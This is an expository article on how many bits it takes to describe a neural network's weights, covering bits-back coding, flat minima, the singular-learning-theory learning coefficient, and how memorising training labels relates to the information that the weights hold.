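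Weights can stay at their prior only if the network still predicts well when they take random values. One way to ensure this is to switch off a hidden unit. If the unit's output always lies between 0 and 1, fixing its outgoing weight at 0 ± 0.01 makes the unit's effect on the next layer negligible. Describing that weight takes 4.1 nats, and all the weights into the unit, however many there are, can then stay at the prior and add nothing to the description length.

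Adding up the information weight by weight assumes that the noise in different weights is independent, which can greatly overstate the total. Suppose again that a model predicts the sum of its weights, now with 10,000 of them, and that the data determine the sum to within ±1. If the noise is independent, it needs a standard deviation of 0.01 in each weight, and at 4.1 nats per weight the total is 41,000 nats. If the noise can be correlated, so that an increase in one weight offsets a decrease in another, only the sum has to be described, which takes 4.1 nats. Hinton and van Camp knew that their method overestimates the information when the noise is correlated, and hoped that training would push the noise towards independence.

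### Bits-back without the labels

The refund in step 5 requires the receiver to rerun the training, which takes the labels, so someone who only wants to store the network gets no refund. Havasi and colleagues found a way to encode the weights alone in nearly the same length. Sender and receiver use the same random number generator to produce the same list of about e^KL samples from the prior. The sender picks one at random, favouring those much more probable under q than under p, and transmits its position in the list, which takes KL nats. A list for a whole network would be impossibly long, so they split the weights into blocks. A block allotted 16 bits needs a list of 65,536 samples.

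The method reduced LeNet-5 to 3.03 kilobytes with a test error of 0.69%, slightly lower than the original's. This is about 24,000 bits for some 430,000 weights, or 0.06 bits per weight. Encoding the 60,000 training labels without a network takes 199,000 bits, about eight times as many. VGG-16, a larger network trained on CIFAR-10, went from 60 megabytes to 384 kilobytes with almost no change in error. Its description, at about 0.2 bits per weight, is still more than 18 times as long as its training labels. These results show that LeNet-5 compresses its labels, but they do not show this for VGG-16, which may or may not have a shorter code.

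### Hinton and van Camp's experiment

Hinton and van Camp tested their method on predicting how effective a molecule is from 128 measurements. They trained a network with 521 weights on 105 examples. The error below is relative to always guessing the average, which scores 1.

| Method | Relative error on 420 test molecules |
|---|---|
| Linear regression, no penalty | 35.6 |
| Network, no penalty | 0.967 |
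| Network, weight decay tuned on part of the training set | 0.317 |
| Network, penalty on the information in the weights | 0.286 |

They described these results as preliminary, and the advantage over weight decay is small. When they applied the full penalty from the start, training quickly made all the weights equal, so the network used only its output bias and always predicted the average. To avoid this, they multiplied the KL term by a coefficient, called beta in later work, which they raised in steps from 0.05 to 1.

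The useless network had the shortest total message of all the solutions they found. They called this "a serious embarrassment" for the MDL principle or for their way of describing weights. The second explanation is at least plausible, since their code could be using too many bits for the better networks, for example because it ignores correlations. Either way, the penalty helped because training stopped at a solution that did not have the shortest message.

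### What the prior decides

The number of nats needed to describe a weight depends on the prior. The weight at 1.5 ± 0.01 takes 5.2 nats under a prior centred at 0 with standard deviation 1, 6.4 if the standard deviation is 10, and 114 if it is 0.1. If the prior is centred at 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the weight takes 0 nats.

Choosing the prior after training can make the bit count misleadingly low. Hinton and van Camp fitted their prior, a mixture of five Gaussians, to the weights and ignored the bits needed to send it. That is reasonable when 14 numbers describe the prior for 521 weights. With a separate fitted prior for each weight, however, the weights would take no bits, because all the information would be in the priors. *Soft Weight-Sharing for Neural Network Compression* (2017) likewise requires the number of bits needed to transmit the prior to be negligible.

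A prior can contain a lot of information, as long as it is fixed before anyone sees the data. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, adapted Llama-Guard-3-8B, an existing model with 8 billion weights, to classify whether chatbot replies are safe. The receiver already has the original model, so only the change needs describing. They trained one number for each of the model's 32 layers and rounded it to 2 bits, which takes 64 bits in total. Storing a separate 16-bit scale for each layer brought the description to 576 bits, so they used one scale for all layers, which cut it to 80. Marking where the message ends brings it to 91. Without the original model in the prior, the description would take billions of bits.

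Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, tried to make the choice of prior less arbitrary. They proved that some two-part codes are universal, meaning that their shortest message for any dataset is longer than that of any other two-part code by at most a constant that does not depend on the data. This constant is negligible only for sufficiently complex datasets, so the choice of prior still matters on a small dataset.

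They also compared two transformers trained with such a code in mind to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Both classified every training string correctly. Training from random weights gave a network that took 2.8 million bits to describe and was right on 60.4% of strings longer than those in the training set. Training from hand-constructed weights gave one that took 870 bits and was right on all the longer strings. The code therefore gave the more accurate network a much shorter description, but training from random weights did not find that network.

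### The link to Bayesian training

The bits-back message has the same length as a quantity that Bayesian statisticians reached by another route. Honkela and Valpola show that

KL(q‖p) + average of −log p(D | w) over q = −log p(D) + KL(q‖posterior)

Here p(D) is the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior, the quantity that the BIC approximates, and the posterior is the distribution over weights given by Bayes' rule. Minimising the left side is called variational Bayesian training. The right side is smallest when q is the posterior, and the message then takes exactly −log p(D) nats. With any simpler q, such as independent Gaussians, the message is longer by the second KL term.

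Blier and Ollivier trained a network with three hidden layers of 200 units on handwritten digits, minimising the total number of bits needed to describe the weights (the KL term) and the labels given those weights. With the true labels, this total was smaller than the number of bits needed to send the labels without a network, and about half of it described the weights. With random labels, the KL term fell to zero and the network predicted every class with equal probability. Ordinary training memorises random labels, but memorising them doesn't reduce this total, because each bit stored in the weights saves at most one bit on the labels.

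Blier and Ollivier's best variational code for CIFAR-10 took 89,000 bits, including the weights, which is just over half of the 166,000 needed to send the labels without a model. It used a small network that classified fewer than 70% of the test images correctly, well below what ordinary training achieves. They concluded that variational codes are surprisingly inefficient, since a prequential code, which never sends the weights explicitly, took only 45,300 bits with a network that was 93.3% accurate. The variational figure is therefore a loose upper bound on the information that a good network needs. Part of the excess may come from using independent noise for each weight, because such noise cannot follow the directions in weight space along which the loss is flat.

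## How the shape of the loss surface sets the number of bits

The loss is like the height of a surface over weight space, and training descends to a low point, or minimum. If the surface is flat there, the weights can change a lot before the loss rises noticeably, so a sender can round them heavily and describe them in few bits. If the surface is steep there, the sender has to transmit the weights to many digits.

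### Flat minima

*Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) defines a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays nearly constant. It also gives a code for a weight in such a region. Sender and receiver agree on an interval that contains every possible value, say −8 to 8. The sender halves the interval, sends one bit for the half that contains the weight, and repeats this until the remaining interval lies within the weight's tolerance. A weight that can move by 0.5 in either direction takes at most 5 bits, and one that can move by only 0.001 takes at most 14.

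The total number of bits for the weights is a constant minus the logarithm of the volume of the box that the tolerances span. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber added this quantity to the training loss and tested it on 200 noisy points in two classes. Only one of the two input coordinates mattered, and noise made an error of 9.27% unavoidable. Ten networks with 20 hidden units, trained in the ordinary way, ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that minimum. Ten trained with the penalty ended 0 to 0.25 points above it. They used a single hidden unit and ignored the irrelevant coordinate.

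How precisely a weight must be described depends on the curvature h of the total loss in that weight's direction, which is the weight's diagonal entry in the Hessian. Noise with standard deviation s raises the average loss by ½hs², while describing the weight takes −log s nats plus a constant. If the objective adds β to the loss for each nat, it is smallest when s² = β/h, and the weight then takes ½ log(h/β) nats plus a constant. A weight with 100 times the curvature takes 2.3 more nats.

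Achille and Soatto derived a bound of this kind for noise proportional to the size of each weight. They assumed a log-uniform prior, whose density is proportional to 1/|w|. In their model the information in the weights is at most ½ Σ log(wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ) plus a constant, where Hᵢᵢ is the curvature for weight i. From this they obtained

information in the weights ≤ (d/2) [log ‖w‖² + log ‖H‖\* − log(d²β/2)]

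Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and ‖H‖\* is the nuclear norm of the Hessian. At a minimum of the loss, this norm is the sum of the curvatures. (The proposition as printed has an extra factor of d in the last term, but the proof gives this form.) For weights of a given size, the bound is lower at a flatter minimum.

The bound is loose when curvatures differ widely, because it treats them all as equal to their average. For four weights of size 1 with curvatures 1,000, 50, 1 and 0.01, and β = 2, adding up the information weight by weight gives 3.1 nats, while the bound gives 11.1. The log-uniform prior also has infinite total probability, so the constant is arbitrary, and the formula can compare two solutions but cannot give an absolute number of bits. Achille and Soatto acknowledge that it leads only to a vacuous bound on test error.

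### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that, in many ordinary networks, scaling up the weights into a hidden unit and scaling down the weights out of it by the same factor can change flatness without changing the network's function.

Two minima of the loss can give the same function but differ in sharpness. For example, a network with one hidden unit and two weights predicts w₂ · max(0, w₁x). If its only training example is x = 1, y = 1, the squared error is (w₁w₂ − 1)² when w₁ is positive. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function and zero loss. The sum of the curvatures along the two weights is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1), so the second minimum is about 50 times as sharp.

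Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum of such a network with a nonzero Hessian has an equivalent minimum whose largest curvature is arbitrarily large. In deep networks, rescaling can make many directions sharp at once. Measuring flatness by the volume of the surrounding low-loss region doesn't help, because the valley of equivalent weights is infinitely long. Every minimum therefore has infinite volume, and by this measure all minima are equally flat.

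Achille and Soatto reply that a flat minimum has low information but a minimum with low information need not be flat. The two-weight network is an example. The product wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ is 2 for each weight at both minima, because a 10% error in either weight changes the prediction by 10% whatever the scale. The weight-by-weight estimate of the information is therefore the same at both minima, although the bound that uses the sum of curvatures is 7.8 nats higher at the sharper one. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) also reports experiments on synthetic tasks in which both sharp and flat models generalised perfectly.

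The description length also depends on the prior. Dinh and colleagues point out that KL divergence, unlike flatness, does not depend on the choice of coordinates. Recording a weight in units ten times smaller divides its curvature by 100, but it rescales the prior and the noise distribution by the same factor, so the description length stays the same. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) showed in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* that converting the measure of distance in weight space along with the weights makes Hessian measures independent of the choice of coordinates too.

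Rescaling a network's layers is a different operation, because it moves the weights to another point in the same space. Kristiadi and colleagues left such symmetries to future work. Whether the description length changes depends on the prior. Suppose each weight has noise of 10% of its size. Under a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the weights (1, 1) take 4.6 nats and (10, 0.1) take 54, so the sender can choose the shorter description. Under a log-uniform prior, both pairs take the same number of nats, because that prior gives equal probability to equal ratios. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) likewise removes the effect of layer rescaling by weighting the Hessian by the weights.

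### Counting bits by volume

The curvature formula fails for a direction in which the loss doesn't rise at all, because ½ log(h/β) goes to minus infinity as h goes to zero, which makes no sense as a number of bits. Measuring the volume of the low-loss region avoids this problem. If 1/1,024 of the allowed weight space has a loss within ε of the optimum, it takes ten bits to specify that region.

Let V(ε) be the volume of the region. If the loss curves upwards in every direction, the region is an ellipsoid whose width in each direction is proportional to √ε, so V(ε) is proportional to ε^(d/2). The curvatures affect only the constant of proportionality. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models where different weights can give the same function, covers the general case. For small ε,

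V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m − 1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. Three example losses, each with two weights, show how λ can be smaller than d/2 = 1. Each weight lies between −1 and 1, so the total area is 4.

- **A bowl, w₁² + w₂².** The region is a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1.
- **A trough, w₁².** The second weight has no effect. The region is a strip of width 2√ε and length 2, with area 4√ε, so λ = 1/2.
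- **A cross, w₁²w₂⁴.** This is the loss, up to a constant factor, of a model that predicts w₁w₂²x when the true output is always 0. It is zero along both axes. If |w₂| is below ε^(1/4), any w₁ will do, and otherwise |w₁| has to be below √ε/w₂². The area is 8ε^(1/4) − 4√ε, so λ = 1/4.

| Loss | λ | Bits at ε = 0.0001 | Bits at ε = 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 13.6 | 26.9 |
| w₁² | 1/2 | 6.6 | 13.3 |
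| w₁²w₂⁴ | 1/4 | 2.4 | 5.7 |

Reducing ε by a factor of 10,000 means halving it 13.3 times, which takes 13.3 more bits for the bowl, 6.6 for the trough and 3.3 for the cross. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) describes λ as roughly the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small. Every entry of the Hessian is zero at the centre of the cross, so counting curved directions would give zero parameters there, although the weights still take some bits to describe.

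Lau and colleagues applied the same definition to a small ball around a single minimum, which gives a local learning coefficient that can differ between minima of the same network. Using a ball also avoids the infinite volumes that Dinh and colleagues found. Lau and colleagues proved that any smooth, invertible change of variables near the minimum leaves the coefficient unchanged. In the rescaled two-weight network, the low-loss strip is about seven times narrower at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1), so locating it takes 2.8 more bits at any small ε. But the width is proportional to √ε at both points, so λ is 1/2 at both.

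### A description-length theorem for redundant weights

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connected λ to the two-part code, which sends the model and then the data. They measured how much longer the message is than one from a sender who already knows the true distribution of the data. They proved that there is a two-part code for which this excess length is

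λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a term that stays bounded as n grows

The code works as follows:

1. Sender and receiver agree on a finite list of functions such that every function the model can represent is within a KL divergence of ε from one on the list.
2. A listed function's code length is minus the logarithm of the fraction of weight space that comes within ε of it. Functions that many weight settings produce therefore have short codes.
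3. The sender picks the listed function closest to the best fit, sends its code, and then sends the data encoded with it.

The best ε is proportional to 1/n, for the same reason that the BIC's precision is 1/√n per weight. A finer list would lengthen the function's code without shortening the data part by more than a constant, and a much coarser list would lengthen the data part by more than it shortened the function's code. With ε proportional to 1/n, the fraction of weight space shrinks roughly as n^(−λ), so minus its logarithm is roughly λ log n.

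For 50,000 examples, λ log n is 10.8 nats for the bowl, 5.4 for the trough and 2.7 for the cross. The bowl's value equals the BIC's (d/2) log n, as it does for any regular model, meaning one that meets the BIC's conditions, because the loss curves upwards in all d directions and each contributes 1/2 to λ. In a singular model, which does not meet those conditions, λ is below d/2 and depends on the true function as well as the architecture.

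In principle, the theorem avoids the BIC's absurd result for the small Inception network. If λ is below about 10,600, or 0.6% of the number of weights, replacing d/2 with λ makes the penalty smaller than the 115,000 nats needed to encode the labels. However, the bounded term that the theorem leaves out can depend on d. In a regular model, it includes half the logarithm of each curvature, one for each weight. With 33 weights per image, the network may not have enough data for λ log n to dominate this term.

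The proof also assumes that the examples are independent, that some setting of the weights gives exactly the true distribution, and that every probability the model assigns stays above a fixed minimum. The independence assumption fits language poorly, and Urdshals and colleagues call it a severe theoretical weakness. They suggest treating each chunk of text that fits into the model's context as one independent example.

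The learning coefficient λ also affects which solution gives the shortest message. Encoding n examples with a minimum whose average loss is L per example takes about nL + λ log n nats. Suppose one solution has λ = 10 and another has λ = 50 but a loss 0.1 nats lower per example. The simpler solution gives the shorter message up to about 3,200 examples, and the more accurate one does after that. Singular learning theory calls such a switch a phase transition. With little data, a less accurate solution can give the shorter message even when the network has enough weights for both.

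### Estimating the learning coefficient

Exact values of λ are known for only a few kinds of network, and large transformers are not among them. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) lists reduced-rank regression and deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear units, as known cases and adds upper bounds for networks with one hidden layer and smooth units.

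Lau and colleagues therefore estimate it by sampling. Starting from the trained weights w\*, they take noisy gradient steps that explore the weights nearby, while a spring-like force of strength γ pulls them back towards w\*. The estimate is

n b × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at w\*)

where b sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss. The theory calls for b = 1/log n. If the loss is quadratic and γ is small, each curved direction contributes 1/2 and each flat one contributes 0, so the estimate for a regular model is d/2.

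They checked the method against the known values of λ for deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights and found it accurate. When they then trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower estimates of λ and higher test accuracy, even though most of the networks reached a training loss near zero.

### Rounding the weights of language models

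Urdshals and colleagues tested whether models with a larger λ are harder to compress. They used Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, all trained on the same text in the same order. They took copies of each model saved between training steps 2,000 and 90,000. In each copy, they rounded every weight to one of n_q evenly spaced levels, choosing the range of the levels to keep the loss low, and found the smallest n_q that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Once the loss had risen by about that much, coarser rounding made it rise steeply.

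Copies from later in training had higher estimates of λ and needed more levels. Over much of the training run, the critical n_q rose almost linearly with λ. A straight line accounted for at least 98% of the variation for each model (R² ≥ 0.98), though the fits leave out some of the copies. Other ways of damaging the models gave weaker support. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, the size needed mostly rose with λ, but for the largest model it levelled off late in training. Results for randomly removing attention heads, which combine information from different tokens, were too irregular to compare with λ.

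The high R² is weaker evidence than it looks. Both the estimated λ and the critical n_q rise during training, and plots of n_q against the training step look much like plots against λ. Any quantity that grows steadily during training might therefore fit as well. The theory also predicts something slightly different. It compares the volume of one rounding cell with the volume of the low-loss region, which gives

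bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

The number of bits per weight is log₂ n_q, so log₂ n_q should be linear in λ, whereas the straight-line fits use n_q itself.

A more serious problem is that the estimates are only in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights, and Urdshals and colleagues describe such values as unrealistic. With λ = 500 and ε = 0.5, the formula gives 0.00000007 bits per weight for the largest model, which can't be right for a scheme that rounds each weight separately. The figure is too low partly because the formula accounts only for volume. The low-loss region is long and thin, while a rounding cell is a cube, so the cell has to be small in every direction to fit.

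The estimator's settings probably matter as well. The theoretical value of b was too small for stable sampling, so Urdshals and colleagues set nb to 30 and γ to 300. If the loss is quadratic, a direction with curvature h (of the average loss) then contributes ½ × 30h/(30h + 300), which is half the corresponding term in MacKay's effective dimension with z = 300. A direction with h = 10 contributes only 1/4, and directions with much less curvature contribute almost nothing. The estimates may still show which of two copies of a model is more complex, but they don't give the number of bits needed to describe either one.

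### Does a small learning coefficient explain generalisation?

Watanabe's theory also links λ to test error. For Bayesian learning, which averages predictions over the posterior instead of using a single set of weights, the expected excess loss on new data is about λ/n. With 50,000 examples, λ = 1,000 gives 0.02 nats per example. Setting λ to half the Inception network's weight count would give 16 nats, far worse than the 2.3 nats of random guessing. Jesse Hoogland argued on similar grounds in *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* (2023) that redundancy in the weights makes networks favour simple functions that generalise.

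Joar Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that a function with a low λ need not be simple. Skalse's example is a polynomial of degree 4 in which each coefficient is a product of weights, from one weight for the constant term to five for x⁴. The constant function 1 and x⁴ both fit the only training point, (1, 1). Skalse claims that x⁴ has the lower λ because five weights can change in more ways without changing their product.

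The calculation doesn't support this claim. Each of the five coefficients contributes 1/2 to λ, whether or not its target is zero, so λ is 5/2 for both functions. The multiplicity m is 11 for the constant and 7 for x⁴, which slightly favours the constant. But other models do behave as Skalse describes. One such model has a single weight w and predicts w³ + (1 − w³)x⁴. It gives the constant 1 at w = 1, where λ is 1/2, and x⁴ at w = 0, where λ is only 1/6. Every value of w fits the training point, and for small ε far more values come close to x⁴ than to the constant. A low λ therefore favours good predictions only if the architecture gives the plausible functions the most volume in weight space.

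Daniel Murfet, who co-wrote both papers on the learning coefficient, accepted the general point in the discussion that followed. Murfet separates the question of how overparameterised models can generalise at all, given the BIC, from the question of why neural networks in particular do. Murfet thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering the first question but gives no deep reason why networks generalise well on natural data. In Murfet's view the theory still makes progress by reducing the second question to why networks reach both a low loss and a low λ on such data.

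Hoogland replied that Skalse's polynomial has the same symmetries at every setting of its weights, while a network has additional ones at some settings. For example, a network with one input can represent a function made of straight pieces. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the point where they meet can slide along the line without changing the function, so the weights for this simpler function can vary in an extra direction. Another participant sketched a similar argument for a network with one more hidden unit than the true function needs, since the spare unit's weights can vary in several ways. Skalse agreed that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, but maintained that this is an assumption about networks, not a result of the theorems.

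They also disagreed about how well the theory's idealised assumptions match real training. Skalse argues that results for unlimited data are of little interest, since classical theory already explains why any well-behaved model generalises with enough examples. Murfet thinks that how much data the formulas need is an empirical question. He reports that they work surprisingly well with fairly few examples in toy networks, but their accuracy for large language models remains an open question. Hoogland's biggest doubt was whether results about Bayesian learning apply to gradient descent. Skalse considers this a minor problem, because the two tend to find similar functions in experiments.

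## Information about the training data stored in the weights

A code for a network's weights can include digits unrelated to the training data, such as those left over from the random initial weights. Achille and Soatto proposed a measure that counts only the information the weights contain about the training set. They also distinguished what a network learns about the data's underlying distribution from the labels it memorises.

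### Mutual information between weights and data

Training is partly random. The training set D is a random sample from some source, the initial weights are random numbers, and gradient descent usually goes through the examples in random order. Repeating the whole procedure would give different weights each time. Let q(w|D) be the distribution of the weights that training produces from a particular D, and let q(w) be the average of these distributions over all the training sets the source could produce. The information in the weights is the mutual information

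I(w; D) = average over D of KL(q(w|D) ‖ q(w))

If the training procedure ignores the data, q(w|D) is the same for every D and the information is zero, even though the weights may be millions of random digits. If the weights contain a copy of the training set, the information equals the training set's entropy.

A model with one weight, w, shows what this quantity includes. Suppose the source is a number θ drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The training set is 100 measurements of θ, each with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. Training sets w to the average measurement and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. The variance of w is 1.01 + s² for someone who knows neither θ nor the training set, 0.01 + s² for someone who knows only θ, and s² for someone who knows the training set. The mutual information between w and θ is half the natural logarithm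 of the ratio of the first variance to the second. The mutual information between w and the training set is half the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first variance to the third. The table gives the values in nats.

| Noise s | Total, I(w; D) | About θ | About the noise in the measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 2.31 | 1.97 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 2.30 | 2.31 |
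| 0.001 | 6.91 | 2.31 | 4.61 |

As s shrinks, the weight records the average more precisely. Its information about θ levels off at 2.31 nats, because the 100 noisy measurements contain no more than that. Further digits describe the noise in these particular measurements, which doesn't help predict a new one.

According to *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026), the most established theories of generalisation based on description length, priors and mutual information all depend on I(w; D), the information that the weights w hold about the training set D. This can be far smaller than the number of weights. One reason to expect a small value is that networks compress well. Under any code chosen before seeing the data, the average description of the weights is at least I(w; D) bits long. The version of LeNet-5 that Havasi and colleagues compressed to 3 kilobytes can therefore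 hold only about 24,000 bits about its 60,000 training images and their labels. This limit doesn't apply to the original network, which may have held more information that the compression removed.

### How memorising labels lowers the loss

Achille and Soatto split the expected training loss into four terms. Here x stands for all the training images, y for all their labels, and θ for whatever determines the source, such as the rule that links images to labels. Let p(y|x,w) be the best possible prediction of the labels from the images and the weights, and q(y|x,w) the network's actual prediction. Then

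training loss = H(y | x, θ) + I(θ; y | x, w) + KL(p(y|x,w) ‖ q(y|x,w)) − I(y; w | x, θ)

The last two columns of the table give each term, in nats, for 50,000 random labels in ten classes.

| Term | What it measures | Network that guesses | Network that has memorised the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic error, H(y given x, θ) | Uncertainty about the labels for someone who knows the source exactly | 115,000 | 115,000 |
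| Sufficiency, I(θ; y given x, w) | What the labels reveal about the source that the weights have missed | 0 | 0 |
| Efficiency, KL(p ‖ q) | Extra loss from using the information in the weights badly | 0 | 0 |
| Overfitting, −I(y; w given x, θ) | Information in the weights about the labels that is not about the source | 0 | −115,000 |
| Training loss | | 115,000 | 0 |

The formula follows from the definitions. The loss is the entropy of the labels given the images and weights, H(y | x, w), plus the efficiency term, which is the extra code length from using q instead of p. H(y | x, w) equals H(y | x, w, θ), the entropy of the labels given the images, weights and source, plus the sufficiency term. H(y | x, θ) equals H(y | x, w, θ) plus I(y; w | x, θ). Subtracting the equation for H(y | x, θ) from the one for H(y | x, w) and adding the efficiency term gives the formula.

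Only the overfitting term has a minus sign. Ordinary training minimises the loss, and it can do so by storing labels in the weights, even when the images contain no information about them. Training cannot lower the intrinsic error, so the loss can fall below it only if the weights store labels.

In *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights* (2020), Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues calculated how much information about the labels the weights must store to reach a given training accuracy. They considered handwritten digits, with each training label changed to a random wrong one with probability 0.8. Specifying a label then takes 3.26 bits, even if the true digit is known. They proved that if the weights hold no information about the labels beyond what the images reveal, the network gets at least 80% of the training labels wrong on average. With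 1 bit per example it gets at least 40.5% wrong, and getting them all right takes the full 3.26 bits per example.

Harutyunyan and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers on digits with corrupted labels. A perfect digit classifier would match 20% of these labels. With weight decay or with dropout, which switches off random units at each step, training accuracy soon passed 20%, so the weights must have been storing wrong labels, and accuracy on clean digits fell. The researchers prevented this with a second network that predicted the weight updates without access to the labels. Training accuracy then stayed at 20%, and accuracy on clean digits was good.

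The overfitting term does not detect every kind of memorising. It can never be larger than the intrinsic error, which is zero if each image determines its label, so the overfitting term is then zero too. In that case, all four terms are zero for a network that stores a list of the correct training labels, as they are for a network that has learned the rule relating images to labels, although the list is useless for new images. I(w; D) differs between the two networks once there are enough examples, because the list then takes far more information to store than the rule.

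### Why a list grows and a rule does not

Storing n labels from ten equally common classes takes 2.30n nats. Achille and Soatto argue that the information needed to learn the source is at most H(θ), the number of nats that specify the source, which does not depend on n. Suppose a rule for recognising the ten classes takes 20,000 nats. A list of labels for 5,000 images is shorter than the rule, at 11,500 nats, but a list for 50,000 images takes 115,000 nats, and a list for a million takes 2.3 million.

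The bound H(θ) is finite only if the source is one of a countable set of possibilities. If θ is a real number, as in the example with 100 measurements, more data determine it more precisely. The training set's information about θ is then ½ log(1 + n), which is 2.31 nats for 100 measurements and 4.61 for 10,000. It grows logarithmically, as in the BIC, rather than staying constant. This growth is still negligible compared with linear growth, so the contrast holds.

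Real data may not come from a source that a network can finish learning. Language contains many facts that appear only once or twice, and a model has to store each separately. Morris and colleagues credit Brown and colleagues (2021) with a statistical definition of memorisation much like Achille and Soatto's overfitting term. Brown and colleagues used it to study tasks in which memorising helps a model learn.

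Morris and colleagues used this definition to measure memorisation in language models. The true source of English text is unknown, so they used a larger model of the same family, trained on much more data, as a stand-in. If a model gives a training text a shorter code than the stand-in does, the bits saved count as memorised. A model that outputs the correct value of 2¹⁰⁰ has therefore not necessarily memorised it, because a good model of text could work it out. With more training text, the amount memorised rose until it reached the model's capacity, then fell as the model learned patterns that many texts share.

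Experiments on image classifiers give indirect support for the contrast. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained convolutional networks on between one sixteenth and all of the CIFAR-10 training set, and measured the width a network needed to fit every training label within 100 passes through the data. The required width grew roughly as a power of the number of images. With the batch size and learning rate fixed, the exponent was 0.2 to 0.4 for true labels, about 0.4 for random labels, and 0.5 to 0.7 when the images were random pixels. The number of weights in most layers grows with the square of the width, so an exponent of 0.5 means the number of weights grows in proportion to the number of images.

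The gap between true and random labels is smaller than the theory suggests. When Attri and Guth increased the batch size and learning rate along with the dataset size, the powers overlapped, at 0.3 to 0.6 for true labels and 0.35 to 0.48 for random ones. Fitting every true label may also involve memorising some unusual or ambiguous pictures, which would add information as the dataset grows. Width also measures how much a network could store, which can be far more than it does store.

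Networks trained on true labels and networks trained on random labels differed more clearly on new images. In one experiment, twenty networks started from different initial weights and memorised the same random labels. They agreed on the training images but made confident, conflicting predictions on the test images. Networks trained on true labels mostly agreed on both.

Arithmetic gives a cleaner test because the rule is short and exact. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye) trained small transformers on half of all the divisions modulo a prime number. For the prime 113, that is 6,328 equations, whose answers take about 43,000 bits to list. These transformers could store 0.785 bits per weight, so memorising the answers would need about 55,000 weights. The smallest networks that answered almost every equation correctly, including those left out of training, had slightly fewer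 weights. Somewhat larger networks could have stored all the answers but still learned the rule without memorising first.

### Adding the information to the loss

Adding I(y; w | x, θ) to the training loss would cancel the overfitting term, so storing labels would no longer lower the total. Nobody can compute it, however, because that would require knowing the source. Achille and Soatto replace it with I(w; D), which is always at least as large because it also counts what the weights hold about the source and the images. Their objective is

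training loss + β I(w; D)

where β is the price of each nat of information. The replacement penalises useful information too, which is why the best value of β need not be 1.

I(w; D) is also out of reach, because q(w) is an average over every training set that the source might have produced. But any fixed prior p(w) gives an upper bound, since

average of KL(q(w|D) ‖ p(w)) = I(w; D) + KL(q(w) ‖ p(w))

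and a KL divergence is never negative. In the one-weight example with s = 0.1, a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 10 gives 4.11 nats instead of 2.31, because it is much wider than the actual distribution of w. With the bound in place of I(w; D) and β = 1, the objective equals the length of Hinton and van Camp's bits-back message.

The best prior in which the weights are independent is the product of their individual distributions over many training runs. Achille and Soatto approximate it with the log-uniform prior, which they say closely matches the weights of trained networks. They multiply each trained weight by noise with mean 1, so that log |wᵢ| is Gaussian with variance αᵢ. Training adjusts both the weights and the αᵢ.

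The bound then has a simple form. On a logarithmic scale the prior is flat. The KL divergence between a distribution and a flat one is a constant minus the distribution's entropy, and a Gaussian with variance αᵢ has entropy ½ log αᵢ plus a constant. Adding up the weights gives

information in the weights ≤ −½ Σ log αᵢ + constant

A weight with noise of about 10% of its size has α = 0.01 and contributes 2.30 nats. Reducing the noise to 1% raises this to 4.61 nats. Each tenfold increase in a weight's precision adds log 10 nats, which equals the information in one random label from ten classes.

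### The switch at β = 1

For random labels, the penalised loss gives a definite prediction. Suppose a network memorises m of n random labels in ten classes and guesses the rest. Its loss is 2.30(n − m) nats, and its weights must hold at least 2.30m nats. At best the objective is therefore

2.30n − 2.30(1 − β)m

If β is below 1, each memorised label lowers this total, so the best solution is to memorise all of them. If β is above 1, each one raises it, so the best solution memorises none. The table gives the total in nats for 10,000 labels.

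| β | No labels memorised | Half memorised | All memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23,000 | 17,300 | 11,500 |
| 1 | 23,000 | 23,000 | 23,000 |
| 2 | 23,000 | 34,500 | 46,100 |

The switch does not depend on the architecture, the number of examples, or how much the network could store. The small AlexNet that Achille and Soatto used has 1.39 million weights. *Local Redundancy* (2026) measured a capacity of 1.0 bits per weight in a vision model trained on synthetic data. At that rate, the small AlexNet could hold about eight times the 166,000 bits in 50,000 random labels.

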